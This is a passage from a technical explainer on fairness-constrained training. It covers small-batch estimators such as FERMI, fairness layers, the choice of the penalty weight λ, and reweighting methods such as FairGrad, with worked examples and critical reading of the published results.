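$$\psi_i=\sum_j f_{ij}\left(\frac{2W_{s_i j}}{\sqrt{\pi_{s_i}}}-\sum_k W_{kj}^2\right)-1 .$$

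The average of $\psi_i$ over the dataset, maximised over $W$, equals the chi-square dependence. At the maximum, $W_{kj}$ is group $k$'s share of the people with prediction $j$, divided by $\sqrt{\pi_k}$. If the batch of eight were the whole dataset, group 1 would have 68% of the approvals (counting a score of 0.7 as 0.7 of an approval), so its entry for approvals would be 0.97 and group 0's would be 0.45. At parity, both would be 0.71.

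Training proceeds in these steps:

1. Count each group's share of the whole dataset once, and set every entry of $W$ to zero.
2. Draw a batch of any size and compute each person's prediction loss and $\psi_i$.
3. Take a step that changes the network's parameters to lower the average of the loss plus $\lambda\psi_i$, holding $W$ fixed.
4. Take a step that changes $W$ to raise the average of $\psi_i$, holding the network fixed.
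5. Repeat from step 2.

No step divides by the number of group members in the batch, so a missing group causes no error. The penalty does not affect the network while $W$ is zero, and starts to do so only as $W$ comes to reflect which group the predictions favour. The gradient is right on average for the current $W$, so the method also relies on $W$ keeping up with changes in the network.

### What FERMI guarantees and how it performs

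Lowy and colleagues prove that FERMI converges for any batch size, meaning that it reaches a point where the gradient of the penalised objective has an average size of at most $\epsilon$. This takes a number of single-example gradient computations proportional to $1/\epsilon^5$, so halving $\epsilon$ takes up to 32 times as much computation. The point it reaches may not be the best solution, as is usual with neural networks. A larger $\lambda$ also requires more steps.

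The proof assumes that the loss and the network's outputs change smoothly with the parameters, that every group appears in the data, and that the average probability of each class stays above some positive number. Without this last condition the method still converges, but the bound worsens to $1/\epsilon^8$. The smoothness condition excludes networks with the common ReLU activation, which has a kink at zero, so the theorem is only a guide for many practical networks. A second theorem extends the result from the training set to the population, for a single pass through a large enough random sample.

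On the Adult dataset, with sex as the attribute, Lowy and colleagues tried batch sizes from 1 to 64. Their naive baseline replaces a random fraction of an unpenalised model's predictions with "no", and they vary the fraction to get a trade-off curve. At a batch size of one, the three rival penalties did not beat this baseline, which is unsurprising because a gap between groups can't be measured from one person. FERMI beat it at that size, and with batches of 4 it almost matched its full-batch results.

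The comparison of FERMI with itself is the best evidence that the rewriting works. FERMI also beat the other methods, including two that aim to minimise the same quantity, when every method used the full dataset at each step. Correcting for small batches cannot explain that advantage, so some of FERMI's lead at small batch sizes probably has another source.

Lowy and colleagues also treated colour as the sensitive attribute in a test on the MNIST dataset. They trained networks on handwritten digits coloured so that colour gave away the digit, then tested them on black-and-white digits. As batches shrank, the competing methods' test error rose by 10 to 20 points, and FERMI's rose much less. FERMI with batches of 64 still outperformed the others with batches of over 1,000. In detecting toxic comments, where the aim was equal false-positive rates between religious groups, FERMI and MinDiff performed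 similarly at a batch size of 128, and FERMI did better at 16.

Because each person contributes separately to the penalty, FERMI also works when some group labels are missing. Lowy and colleagues hid 90% of the entries for sex in Adult at random, leaving about 3,000 people for computing the penalty. FERMI did slightly worse than with all the labels, while the other methods barely beat the naive baseline. The result depends on the labels being missing at random. If people who decline to give their sex or race tend to have different scores from those who answer, the gap computed from the remaining labels will be wrong, and no correction for batch size will fix it.

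### Gaps that appear only on new people

Even a perfectly estimated penalty measures the gap only on the training set. In *Fairness Overfitting in Machine Learning*, Laakom and colleagues define the fairness generalisation error as the gap on new data minus the gap on the training data. On COMPAS, networks trained with no penalty and with each of three fairness penalties all had larger gaps on new people than on the training data, especially when the training set was small. Some penalties increased this error, in certain cases to twice its size without a penalty.

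Their bound on this difference depends on how much information the trained parameters contain about the training examples' features and groups, but not about their labels. The bound also favours groups of equal size, so they tried batch balancing, which draws half of every batch from each group. The table shows the parity gap on test data, in percentage points, without and with balancing. The training sets had 2,500 people for COMPAS and 20,000 for Adult.

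| Data | Mean difference | HSIC | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS, sex | 2.6 → 0.3 | 9.8 → 0.8 | 13.6 → 12.6 |
| COMPAS, race | 1.7 → 0.5 | 5.5 → 1.6 | 15.1 → 14.2 |
| Adult, sex | 3.8 → 2.0 | 2.6 → 0.7 | 2.6 → 0.7 |
| Adult, race | 8.4 → 6.3 | 8.6 → 1.8 | 3.1 → 0.6 |

Balancing reduced the gap in every case. Laakom and colleagues describe the reduction as consistently an order of magnitude, but the table shows one that large only for COMPAS with sex as the attribute, and even there not for mutual information. The gains for mutual information on COMPAS were about one point.

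The theory does not explain these gains well. The bound depends on how many different people from each group are in the training set, and drawing the same people more often does not change that number. With 250 people from COMPAS, balancing cut the gap by sex under the mean-difference penalty from 5.6 to 4.2 points, a much smaller proportional drop than with 2,500. The drop should have been larger with 250 people if balancing worked by reducing overfitting, which is worse when data are scarce.

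A more likely explanation for some of the gains is that balancing strengthens the penalty. For race in Adult, HSIC's factor of $(n_1n_0/B^2)^2$ is 0.0078 in a proportional batch and 0.0625 in a balanced one, so the same $\lambda$ has eight times the effect. The mean difference has no such factor, and on Adult it gained the least from balancing. Its large gains on COMPAS must come from something else, perhaps the less noisy estimate of the gap or the extra weight on the smaller group in the prediction loss. Laakom and colleagues plot accuracy for these comparisons only for COMPAS with sex, so it is unclear how much accuracy was lost to get the smaller gaps on Adult.

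### Enforcing parity inside each batch

A penalty only encourages parity. Troxell and colleagues instead add a "fairness layer" at the end of the network that enforces it on every batch. The layer takes the network's raw outputs $z$ and returns the closest set of outputs whose group averages differ by no more than a tolerance $\epsilon$:

$$\min_{q}\ \sum_i (q_i-z_i)^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad |\bar q_1-\bar q_0|\le\epsilon .$$

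With two groups, if the raw gap $g$ exceeds $\epsilon$, the layer lowers every score in the favoured group and raises every score in the other. Each score in group 1 moves by $(g-\epsilon)n_0/B$ and each score in group 0 by $(g-\epsilon)n_1/B$, so scores in the smaller group move further.

The backward pass also runs through the layer. Wherever the limit is active, the layer removes the part of the gradient that would change the gap between the averages and leaves the rest unchanged. The prediction loss therefore cannot push the network towards a wider gap, and the layer never makes the gradient larger. But the layer also does not push the network to narrow the gap in its raw outputs, so it must stay in place when the network makes predictions after training.

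The layer needs each applicant's group at the time of the decision and in effect gives the groups different cutoffs, so it has the same legal problem as group-specific thresholds. An applicant's result also depends on who else is in the batch.

The guarantee covers average outputs, not decisions. Troxell and colleagues apply the layer to logits in their classification experiments. In the batch of eight, with $\epsilon$ close to zero, the layer lowers group 1's logits by 0.88 and raises group 0's by the same amount. Approvals fall from three to one in group 1 and rise from one to two in group 0. The average logits are now equal, but the hard gap has gone from 50 points in favour of group 1 to 25 points in favour of group 0. Troxell and colleagues chose averages because thresholded decisions would make the layer's optimisation problem non-convex.

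Parity within every batch does not always add up to parity overall, as the earlier pair of batches with group counts of 2 and 6 showed. Troxell and colleagues prove a limit on the difference. If every batch satisfies the tolerance, then the gap over all batches is at most

$$\epsilon+\delta R\left(\frac{1}{\pi}+\frac{1}{1-\pi}\right),$$

where $\pi$ is one group's overall share, $\delta$ is the furthest its share in any batch strays from $\pi$, and $R$ is the largest group average in any batch, ignoring signs. If every batch has the same group shares, $\delta$ is zero and parity per batch implies parity overall. Drawing fixed proportions from each group achieves this. Without it, the bound is loose for small groups. For a 10% group, a $\delta$ of 5 points and an $R$ of 0.3 allow an extra gap of 17 points, although random deviations would largely cancel out in practice.

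Even with fixed shares, small batches make the constraint too strict. If a network's scores are at parity and a batch has 6 people from one group and 58 from the other, the soft gap in the batch is typically 0.11 by chance alone. A layer applied to the scores would remove this gap by moving the smaller group's scores by about 0.10, which would add noise to the predictions of a network that was already fair.

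For small batches at prediction time, Troxell and colleagues replace the strict limit on each batch's gap with a penalty whose weight changes as predictions arrive. The weight rises after a batch whose gap exceeds the tolerance and falls after a batch within it. Individual batches may break the limit, but the average gap across batches, weighted by batch size, is at most $\epsilon$ in the long run. That average matches the overall gap only if group shares are stable, and the result does not bound the gap in the first few batches.

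The clearest alternative to the layer is to train a network without any fairness term and adjust its outputs in the same way afterwards. On CelebA and FairFace, with five network designs for each, the layer was more accurate than this alternative in all ten comparisons, by 0.3 to 4.3 points. In 25 random splits of 2,102 small-business loans, both methods met the constraints every time, and the layer ranked applicants by risk 1.5% better on average.

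Troxell and colleagues also report far larger gains over penalties, but these mean little. Their penalised image networks were about 50% accurate on CelebA and 55% on FairFace, which suggests they had collapsed to giving the same answer for every image. The experiments required tolerances of 0.001 or less on average logits, which led to extreme penalty weights.

The layer had the lowest test loss on 22 to 27 of 32 artificial regression datasets, depending on the batch sizes for training and prediction. With large batches, it did worse on six to eight datasets where the outputs also had to stay within a narrow range. Troxell and colleagues suspect that training gets stuck when the constraints are tight, and that adjusting the outputs afterwards avoids this.

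## How is the penalty weight chosen?

Correcting for small batches makes the penalty more accurate, but the developer still has to choose the penalty weight $\lambda$, which the definition of parity does not determine.

### Why λ has no natural unit

The effect of $\lambda$ depends on the scales of the prediction loss and the penalty. If a program sums the cross-entropy over a batch of 1,024 people instead of averaging it, the prediction loss becomes 1,024 times larger, and $\lambda$ has to grow by the same factor to have the same effect. Similarly, if a model predicts wages with a squared-error loss, switching from thousands of dollars to dollars multiplies the loss by a million but the absolute gap by only a thousand, so $\lambda$ has to be a thousand times larger.

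The right weight also depends on the surrogate and the batch size. For race in Adult, squared covariance and the squared mean difference differ by a factor of 128. Without the small-batch correction, a weight that works with batches of 1,024 can flatten the smaller group's scores with batches of 64.

*Doubly-Regressing Approach for Subgroup Fairness* (2025) used different ranges of penalty weights for the methods it compared on the same tasks. The largest weight tried was 20 for its own method, 100 for a plain sum of absolute gaps and 5,000 for an earlier method for subgroups.

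*Machine Learning with Multitype Protected Attributes* (2025) suggests starting with the ratio of the unpenalised model's validation loss to the value of its fairness term. If the validation cross-entropy is 0.32 and the soft gap is 0.16, the ratio is 2 for the absolute penalty and 12.5 for the squared one. This is only a rough guide to the right order of magnitude, because most of the loss would remain under any model, and the right weight depends on how much the loss rises as the gap closes.

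### Sweeping a logarithmic grid

The usual approach is to train the model many times with different weights. For classification, Rychener and colleagues used 25 values from 0.00001 to 10, each about 1.8 times the one before. For regression, they used 50 values, up to 100 or 1,000 depending on the dataset. For a competing method, they used values from 0.01 to 100,000.

A sweep that tests 25 weights ten times each requires training 250 networks. Rychener and colleagues report an average training time of about 150 seconds on Adult, so the full sweep would take about ten hours of computing.

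Plotting each model's accuracy against its gap gives the trade-off curve. The developer can drop any model that another beats on both measures. Such models occur because the gap does not always shrink as $\lambda$ grows. When Liu and colleagues varied the weight of their Cauchy-Schwarz penalty on Adult from 0.0001 to 0.1, the gap was smallest at 0.05 and clearly larger at 0.1.

Researchers often tune the other settings, such as network size and learning rate, once at $\lambda=0$ and then keep them fixed. *Decision-centric fairness* (2025) does this for a grid of 20 weights. *Machine Learning with Multitype Protected Attributes* does the same, explaining that retuning at every weight would take a lot of computation and make the effect of $\lambda$ harder to isolate. But settings chosen for the unpenalised model may suit a penalised one badly, which makes the penalty appear to reduce performance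 more than it needs to.

### Picking a point on the curve

A sweep produces a menu of models, and the developer needs a rule for choosing one. Here is a made-up example of validation results.

| λ | Accuracy | Parity gap |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 85.3% | 16.7 points |
| 0.1 | 85.0% | 12.0 points |
| 0.3 | 84.5% | 7.5 points |
| 1 | 83.4% | 3.5 points |
| 3 | 81.8% | 1.2 points |
| 10 | 76.0% | 0.1 points |

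A developer who wants the smallest gap that keeps accuracy within one point of the unpenalised model picks $\lambda=0.3$. One who wants the highest accuracy with a gap of at most 4 points picks $\lambda=1$. Both rules are reasonable, but the resulting gaps differ by a factor of two.

A third option is to combine accuracy and fairness into one score. *Penalized Fair Regression for Multiple Groups in Chronic Kidney Disease* (2025) rescales each measure to run from 0 to 1 between bounds the user considers reasonable, then takes a weighted average. Its fairness measure compares true positive rates, not approval rates. The method gives each group its own penalty weight, draws candidate sets of weights at random on a logarithmic scale, and keeps the set with the best score in five-fold cross-validation.

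The choice of bounds can change which $\lambda$ scores best. Suppose we weight accuracy and the gap equally in the table, and take the best accuracy and the worst gap from the unpenalised model. The best score then goes to $\lambda=1$ if the worst acceptable accuracy is 75%, but to $\lambda=0.3$ if it is 82%. The score replaces the choice of $\lambda$ with choices that are easier to discuss, but someone still has to make them. *Decision-centric fairness* likewise says that tuning the penalty weight objectively is often impossible.

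Validation noise affects the approval-rate gap much more than it affects accuracy. For a validation set of 9,000 people, with 10% in the smaller group, an approval rate of 20% and an accuracy of 85%, the standard error is about 0.4 points for accuracy and 1.4 points for the gap. If the set has only 200 people, these rise to 2.5 and 9.4 points.

Choosing the lowest measured gap also favours models whose gaps were underestimated by chance on the validation set. If ten models each had a true gap of 4 points, with independent errors of 1.4 points, the lowest measured gap would average about 1.8 points. The effect is smaller in practice because models with similar penalty weights make similar decisions about the same people, so their errors are correlated. A developer who needs the true gap to be below 5 points can allow for noise by requiring a measured gap below about 2.7 points, and should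 then report the gap on a separate test set.

A $\lambda$ chosen on validation data can lead to large violations of a fairness limit on test data. Troxell and colleagues used validation data from 32 artificial regression datasets to choose $\lambda$ so that the gap in average predictions stayed below 0.05. With batches of 2,000, the resulting models exceeded this limit on test data 11 times. In seven of those cases, the gap was at least about seven times the limit, including four where it was over 15 times.

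Tuning went worse in their loan experiments. Small increases in $\lambda$ often made the network predict that every business would default, or that none would, and the size of the violation often differed widely between validation and test data. They gave up on choosing a weight for these experiments. Their penalty acted on logits and they set a very strict limit of 0.01 on the violation, so a penalty on scores with a looser limit may be easier to tune. But Rychener and colleagues also warn that results can be highly sensitive to $\lambda$.

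Troxell and colleagues also tested a penalty on a wage model for 1,200 employees. It required the average error for each of ten groups to be close to zero, which is a different standard from parity.

| λ | Groups within the limit | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1 of 10 | 0.0827 |
| 1 | 1 of 10 | 0.0924 |
| 10 | 9 of 10 | 0.0938 |
| 100 | 10 of 10 | 0.0933 |

Raising $\lambda$ from 0.01 to 1 increased the error by 12% without bringing any more groups within the limit. A developer who stopped the sweep at 1 could have concluded that the penalty did not work.

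### Weights that change no decisions

Flat stretches like this can occur even with perfect optimisation. *Using Property Elicitation to Understand the Impacts of Fairness Regularizers* (Finocchiaro, 2023) studies when a penalty changes the best decision. Property elicitation is the study of which decision rule minimises the expected value of a loss function. For example, if the loss counts mistakes, the best rule is to approve anyone who is more likely than not to repay.

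For example, a lender might have two applicants from different groups, who repay with true probabilities $q_1=0.8$ and $q_2=0.4$. The prediction loss is the expected share of wrong decisions. The penalty is $\lambda$ times the hard gap, which is 1 if the lender approves only one applicant and 0 otherwise.

| Decision | Expected error | Total at λ = 0.05 | Total at λ = 0.15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve both | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
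| Approve only the first | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.45 |
| Approve only the second | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.85 |
| Approve neither | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

With no penalty, or with a weight $\lambda$ below 0.1, the best decision is to approve only the first applicant. Above 0.1, approving both is best, however large $\lambda$ gets. No weight produces a compromise, because none of the four possible decisions is one.

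For any pair of probabilities, approving only the first applicant is best when

$$q_1\ge\tfrac12+\lambda\quad\text{and}\quad q_2\le\tfrac12-\lambda .$$

When unequal treatment is no longer best, the lender approves both applicants if $q_1+q_2$ is above 1 and neither if it is below 1. If the two probabilities are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, the applicants get different decisions half the time at $\lambda=0$, 32% of the time at 0.1, and never once $\lambda$ reaches 0.5. (Finocchiaro multiplies the gap by a share and the loss by one minus that share. The values here are converted, so a share of one third corresponds to $\lambda=0.5$. The paper also prints the conditions for approving both applicants as those for approving neither, with one inequality reversed.)

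With larger groups, people switch one at a time. Let group 0 have the lower approval rate, and let $\pi_0$ and $\pi_1$ be the groups' shares of the population. Approving one more person from group 0, with repayment probability $q$ below one half, adds $1-2q$ expected mistakes and narrows the gap by one over the group's size. The exchange is worthwhile when $1-2q<\lambda/\pi_0$. The same reasoning applies to group 1, so the best approval thresholds are

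$$\tfrac12-\frac{\lambda}{2\pi_0}\ \text{ for group 0},\qquad \tfrac12+\frac{\lambda}{2\pi_1}\ \text{ for group 1},$$

until the gap closes. If few people have probabilities near one half, a small $\lambda$ changes almost nothing. If many people share nearly the same probability, their decisions all switch at about the same weight.

Finocchiaro trained linear models on two real datasets to see whether this happens in practice. In the German credit data, 73% of applicants aged 25 or over and 58% of younger ones had the favourable label. The average member of each group is more likely than not to repay, so the two-person calculation predicts equal treatment at every $\lambda$. In 30 trained models, changing the weight made no significant difference to any fairness measure.

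In data on heart disease, the rates of the positive label were 75% for one sex and 45% for the other. Because these rates are on opposite sides of one half, the calculation predicts a switch at a $\lambda$ of about 0.05. In the trained models, accuracy tended to fall only when $\lambda$ exceeded about 0.43, which is also where the parity gap improved. The calculation treats everyone in a group as its average member, which is too crude to locate the switch, partly because the models also use each person's own features. It did predict which dataset would respond to the penalty.

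### Adjusting the weight during training

A developer can avoid guessing a weight by setting a tolerance $\varepsilon$, the largest acceptable gap, and letting the training program find the weight. A weight adjusted this way is called a multiplier. The tolerance has a clear unit, since 0.05 means a gap of five percentage points.

*Surrogate Losses for Fairness-Aware Classification* (2026) restates Menon and Williamson's result that minimising error under a limit on the difference in rates is equivalent to minimising a penalised error for some suitable $\lambda$. The same holds for a limit on the ratio, but the penalty then has to weight the groups' rates differently. To enforce the 80% rule, for example, the program would penalise 0.8 times the favoured group's rate minus the other group's rate.

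The result does not give the value of $\lambda$, but we can derive a way to find it. Let

$$D(\lambda)=\min_\theta\big[\text{prediction loss}+\lambda\,(\text{gap}-\varepsilon)\big].$$

The right multiplier is the one that makes $D$ as large as possible, a characterisation that Charpentier and colleagues also use for parity limits in regression. If $\lambda$ changes slightly, $D$ changes at the rate $\text{gap}-\varepsilon$, with the gap measured on the best model for that $\lambda$. To climb towards the maximum, the program raises $\lambda$ when the gap exceeds the tolerance and lowers it otherwise:

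$$\lambda\leftarrow\max\big(0,\ \lambda+\eta\,(\text{gap}-\varepsilon)\big),$$

where $\eta$ sets the size of the step. In practice the program does not wait for the network to reach its best state at each $\lambda$. It alternates between updating the network and updating the multiplier.

Here are three updates with a tolerance of 0.05 and $\eta=5$, starting from zero.

| Update | Current λ | Measured gap | Gap minus tolerance | New λ |
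|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.17 | +0.12 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 0.60 | 0.09 | +0.04 | 0.80 |
| 3 | 0.80 | 0.03 | −0.02 | 0.70 |

The multiplier keeps rising until the gap falls to the tolerance, so by then it is usually too large. It also comes down slowly. The gap cannot be less than zero, so with these settings an update can lower $\lambda$ by at most 0.25, whereas the first update raised it by 0.60. As a result, the model alternates between being too strict and too lax.

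Shrinking the steps dampens the oscillation. Troxell and colleagues divide the step size by the square root of the number of updates so far. With the same measured gaps, $\lambda$ would then go to 0.60, 0.74 and 0.68. However, their multiplier adjusts a trained network's outputs at prediction time, so their guarantee does not cover training.

Sometimes the multiplier never settles. For the two applicants above, the gap is 1 when $\lambda$ is below 0.1 and 0 when it is above. With a tolerance of 0.05, $\lambda$ would keep crossing 0.1 and the decision would keep flipping. If the gap grows with the weight, as Liu and colleagues saw on Adult between 0.05 and 0.1, $\lambda$ can also keep growing, because a wider gap raises it further.

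Batch noise causes a more common failure. In the earlier batch of 64 with six people from the smaller group, the absolute batch gap averages about 0.086 at exact parity. With a tolerance of 0.05, the multiplier would keep rising even though the model had already reached parity, and would stop only after the penalty had reduced the spread of scores by about 40%. When the smaller group makes up 10% of the data, avoiding this requires batches of about 180 people at a tolerance of 0.05 and about 4,400 at a tolerance of 0.01.

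The developer can avoid the problem by measuring the gap on the whole training set once per pass through the data, or by averaging each group's scores over many recent batches. Another option is to use the signed gap with two multipliers, one for each direction:

$$\lambda_+\leftarrow\max\big(0,\lambda_++\eta(g-\varepsilon)\big),\qquad \lambda_-\leftarrow\max\big(0,\lambda_-+\eta(-g-\varepsilon)\big).$$

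The penalty is then $(\lambda_+-\lambda_-)\,g$. At parity, the errors in $g$ cancel on average, so both multipliers drift towards zero. (A penalty of this form is equivalent to giving the groups' examples different weights, which is how several reweighting methods work.)

Updating $\lambda$ as a multiplier during training can find a weight in one run, whereas a sweep needs dozens. But the tolerance applies to the quantity measured during training, usually the soft gap on training data, so the hard gap on new people can still exceed the tolerance. Like $\lambda$, the step size $\eta$ has no natural unit, but a poor choice of $\eta$ usually does less damage than a poor choice of $\lambda$.

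### Limiting the accuracy cost of each update

A developer who cares mainly about accuracy can set the weight according to how much each update harms prediction. Let $a$ be the gradient of the prediction loss and $b$ the gradient of the fairness term. If they point in opposing directions, a step that improves fairness undoes some of the improvement in prediction. The program can then multiply $a$ by a number $c$ and step against $c\,a+b$, which amounts to a penalty weight of $\lambda=1/c$.

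Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Harmless Rawlsian Fairness Regardless of Demographic Prior*, choose $c$ so that the combined step goes at least as far in the direction of $a$ as an ordinary step would:

$$c\ \ge\ 1-\frac{a\cdot b}{\lVert a\rVert^2}.$$

Suppose the prediction gradient is $a=(2,0)$ and the fairness gradient is $b=(-1,1)$. Then $a\cdot b=-2$ and $\lVert a\rVert^2=4$, so $c=1.5$ and the combined gradient is $ca+b=(2,1)$. Its first component matches that of $a$, so prediction improves as fast as it would without a penalty, to a first approximation. The fairness term changes only the second component, where it does not conflict with prediction.

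VFair tries to make the model equally accurate for everyone, rather than aiming for parity. It does this by reducing the standard deviation of the individual losses, without using group labels. This goal leads to a further condition, $c\ge\mu/\sigma$, where $\mu$ is the mean loss and $\sigma$ the standard deviation. Without it, the update could directly raise the loss of people the model already predicts well. VFair uses the larger of the two values of $c$ at every step. In an ablation on five regression datasets, using both conditions kept the error low more reliably than either condition alone or a fixed $c$ of 1.

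In regression, VFair often reduced differences between groups with almost no loss of accuracy. On COMPAS, with the re-arrest label treated as a number to predict, the mean squared error rose from 0.2308 to 0.2315, while the largest difference in error between groups fell from 0.025 to 0.009. However, the original model had little accuracy to lose, since always answering 0.5 gives an error of 0.25 with no difference between groups.

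In classification, VFair brought little improvement when Wang and colleagues measured accuracy, but more when they used the F1 score, which suits data with few positive cases. On CelebA, the largest difference in F1 between groups fell from 19.4 to 14.4 points, with no loss in the overall score. Training took about twice as long as usual.

A parity penalty would benefit less from this approach, because perfect prediction is compatible with equal losses but usually not with parity. In the Fairlearn lending example, a rule that never gives up prediction quality would leave the 40-point gap unchanged. Limiting conflict between gradients can find a fairer model among equally accurate ones, if there are any, but it cannot meet a gap limit that requires giving up accuracy.

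### Changing the trade-off after training

All these methods fix the trade-off during training, so a change in policy can require retraining. YOTO ("You Only Train Once") instead gives the network $\lambda$ as an extra input. It draws a random $\lambda$ at each training step and uses it to rescale and shift the network's internal features. The user then picks $\lambda$ at prediction time. In the original YOTO experiments, the network had to be about twice as wide to match networks trained separately for each $\lambda$.

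*Fair Classification with Efficient and Post-hoc Controllable Fairness-Accuracy Trade-off* (Sakata and Fukuchi, June 2026) proposes a method that adjusts thresholds instead. It builds on FairBayes, which estimates each person's probability of a favourable outcome and applies the two group thresholds derived above, with an adjustable $t$ in place of $\lambda$. The user sets a tolerance, and a binary search on held-out data finds the smallest $t$ that satisfies it. If the groups have shares of 10% and 90%, $t=0.05$ lowers the smaller group's threshold to 0.25 and raises the larger group's to 0.53.

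The new method, GFB (Guidance to Fairest-Boundary), also reshapes the network's features during training. It moves people whose probabilities lie between the ordinary threshold and the threshold for exact parity towards the parity threshold. Their decisions are the first to switch back when the user loosens the tolerance, and each switch recovers a lot of accuracy because the parity decision was most clearly wrong for them. Loosening the tolerance slightly therefore gains more accuracy than with FairBayes.

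The supporting theorem measures only the gain relative to the model at exact parity, so a large gain could reflect a poor starting point. The training objective includes a prediction loss meant to prevent this. Training also estimates the parity threshold from each mini-batch, so the estimate is subject to the same sampling noise as a penalty.

Sakata and Fukuchi compared GFB with FairBayes, YOTO and two methods that need a new training run for each trade-off, EPO and FairBiNN. They tried ten trade-off settings per method, repeated everything five times, and measured the area that each trade-off curve covers, where larger values are better.

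| Data | EPO | FairBiNN | YOTO | FairBayes | GFB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 0.773 | 0.692 | 0.607 | 0.726 | 0.820 |
| UTKFace (face photographs) | 0.846 | 0.888 | 0.748 | 0.820 | 0.858 |
| Adult | 0.724 | 0.755 | 0.649 | 0.785 | 0.801 |
| COMPAS | 0.819 | 0.841 | 0.644 | 0.760 | 0.816 |

GFB beat FairBayes and YOTO on all four datasets, but FairBiNN beat GFB on two. Some differences are small compared with the variation between runs, which had a standard deviation of about 0.04 for GFB on Adult and COMPAS. On a second measure, the number of poor models a method produces across its settings, GFB was best on every dataset, though it was practically tied with FairBayes on Adult. The comparison did not include a sweep over fixed weights for an ordinary penalty, so it does not show how much a developer would lose by replacing a sweep with GFB.

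On CelebA, GFB took about 50 minutes to train and about 0.05 seconds to find new thresholds. EPO took 76 minutes for each setting, or nearly 13 hours for ten. But GFB handles only two groups and yes-or-no outcomes. It also needs each applicant's group at decision time, so it faces the same legal objection as other group-specific cutoffs.

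## How does reweighting examples by the gap differ from adding a penalty?

The training program can also use a multiplier to change the weight of each example's prediction loss, so the network trains on an ordinary weighted loss with no separate fairness term. This works because the classifier affects a group's approval rate only through the mistakes it makes in that group.

### From approval rates to example weights

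Suppose a share $b_s$ of group $s$ has the favourable label. Let $e_{1s}$ be the classifier's error rate on those people (good borrowers it declines) and $e_{0s}$ its error rate on the rest of the group (bad borrowers it approves). The group's approval rate is

$$R_s = b_s(1-e_{1s}) + (1-b_s)\,e_{0s}.$$

Because $b_s$ is fixed by the data, the approval rate is a linear function of the two error rates. It falls when the classifier declines good borrowers and rises when it approves bad ones. In the lending example, three of the five borrowers in group A are good, so a classifier without errors approves 60%. If the classifier's only error is declining one of those three, $e_{1s}$ is 1/3 and the approval rate falls to 40%.

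The overall error rate is also a weighted sum of the four error rates, one for each combination of label and group (a cell). If we add $\lambda(R_1-R_0)$ to the overall error rate and collect the terms, we get

$$\sum_{y,s} q_{ys}\,w_{ys}\,e_{ys} \;+\; \text{a constant},$$

where $q_{ys}$ is the cell's share of the data and $w_{ys}$ is the weight of each person in it. If group 1 has the higher approval rate, $\lambda$ is positive and the weights are as follows.

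| Cell | Weight | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Group 1, favourable label | $1-\lambda/\pi_1$ | Falls |
| Group 1, unfavourable label | $1+\lambda/\pi_1$ | Rises |
| Group 0, favourable label | $1+\lambda/\pi_0$ | Rises |
| Group 0, unfavourable label | $1-\lambda/\pi_0$ | Falls |

Reweighting lowers the loss for declining a good borrower in group 1 and for approving a bad one in group 0. Both mistakes narrow the gap.

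Each group's weights depend on its share $\pi_s$ of the data but not on how common each label is. With shares of 10% and 90% and $\lambda=0.05$, the smaller group's weights are 0.5 and 1.5, while the larger group's are about 0.94 and 1.06. These weights give the same approval thresholds as the earlier calculation.

### Fixed weights

The oldest version sets the weights once, before training, and never looks at the model's predictions. Kamiran and Calders, who also proposed massaging, give each cell the weight

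$$w_{ys}=\frac{\Pr(s)\Pr(y)}{\Pr(s,y)},$$

which is the share the cell would have if label and group were unrelated, divided by its actual share. The program needs very few of these weights. *Evolved Sample Weights for Bias Mitigation* (2025) gives the number as $2^{k+1}$ for a yes-or-no label and $k$ two-valued sensitive attributes.

In the lending example, 40% of the ten applicants are good borrowers. The weights are 0.67 for good borrowers and 1.5 for bad ones in group A, and 2 for good borrowers and 0.75 for bad ones in group B. After weighting, good borrowers make up 40% of each group. The same cells gain and lose weight as before, but the size of each weight comes from the labels alone, so the weights don't change if the trained model still has a gap.

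Ionescu, Hernandez and colleagues (2026), in *Reweighting is not Harmless*, tested these weights on 3,000 simulated datasets for each of six combinations of group size and label frequency. Only 7% to 14% of each group had the favourable label. Where the groups' label rates differed, the weights improved parity partly by lowering the positive prediction rate in the group with the higher label rate, as expected from the table of cells. The pattern held for six kinds of classifier, from logistic regression to neural networks, and overall accuracy hardly changed.

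### FairGrad

Maheshwari and Perrot's *FairGrad* multiplies each batch's losses by weights that depend on how the model currently treats each cell, and it updates these weights after every batch. It covers any fairness standard that is a linear function of the cells' error rates, including parity.

1. The network predicts a label for everyone in the batch.
2. The program computes a fairness level for each cell. For parity, this is the difference between how often the cell's group receives the cell's label as a prediction and how often everyone does.
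3. It adds 0.01 times the fairness level to the cell's multiplier, which starts at zero.
4. It converts the multipliers into new weights, using the linear formula for the approval rate.
5. It multiplies each person's prediction loss by the weight of their cell, averages the results, and updates the network.

In the batch of eight, the model approves 75% of group 1, 25% of group 0 and 50% overall. The fairness level is +0.25 for good borrowers in group 1 and bad borrowers in group 0, and −0.25 for bad borrowers in group 1 and good borrowers in group 0. After one update at a rate of 0.01, the multipliers are ±0.0025, which together act like a single $\lambda$ of 0.005. Since each group is half the data, the weights become 0.99 and 1.01. If the gap stayed at 50 points, the lower weights would reach zero after 100 batches.

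The fairness level only sets weights, so it doesn't need a gradient, and the program can measure the hard gap instead of a surrogate. In the earlier batch with equal mean scores, the soft gap was zero, but FairGrad would measure a gap of 50 points and start to change the weights.

Small batches still matter, but less than with a squared penalty, because the multipliers add up signed differences and chance gaps in opposite directions partly cancel. A single batch can push the weights the wrong way. For a group with 10% of the data and a batch of 64, the typical chance gap of 17 points changes the smaller group's weights by about 0.03. If nothing pulled them back, 100 such batches would typically move them up or down by about 0.28.

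Maheshwari and Perrot varied the batch size from 8 to 2,048 while enforcing equalized odds. Equalized odds requires an error rate for each of the four combinations of group and true label, whereas measuring the parity gap requires only the two groups' approval rates. A batch of eight has only two people per combination on average, so their test probably overstates how large a batch parity requires.

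They also took a network already trained on other images and fine-tuned it on the UTKFace photographs. With FairGrad set to enforce parity, accuracy fell from 86.9% to 84.0% and their parity measure fell from 0.045 to 0.011. The measure is the average size of the fairness levels in step 2, so it is smaller than the parity gap. If there are two groups, it is exactly half the gap, whatever their sizes, and the gap would have fallen from about 9 points to about 2.

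### Why a weight can turn negative

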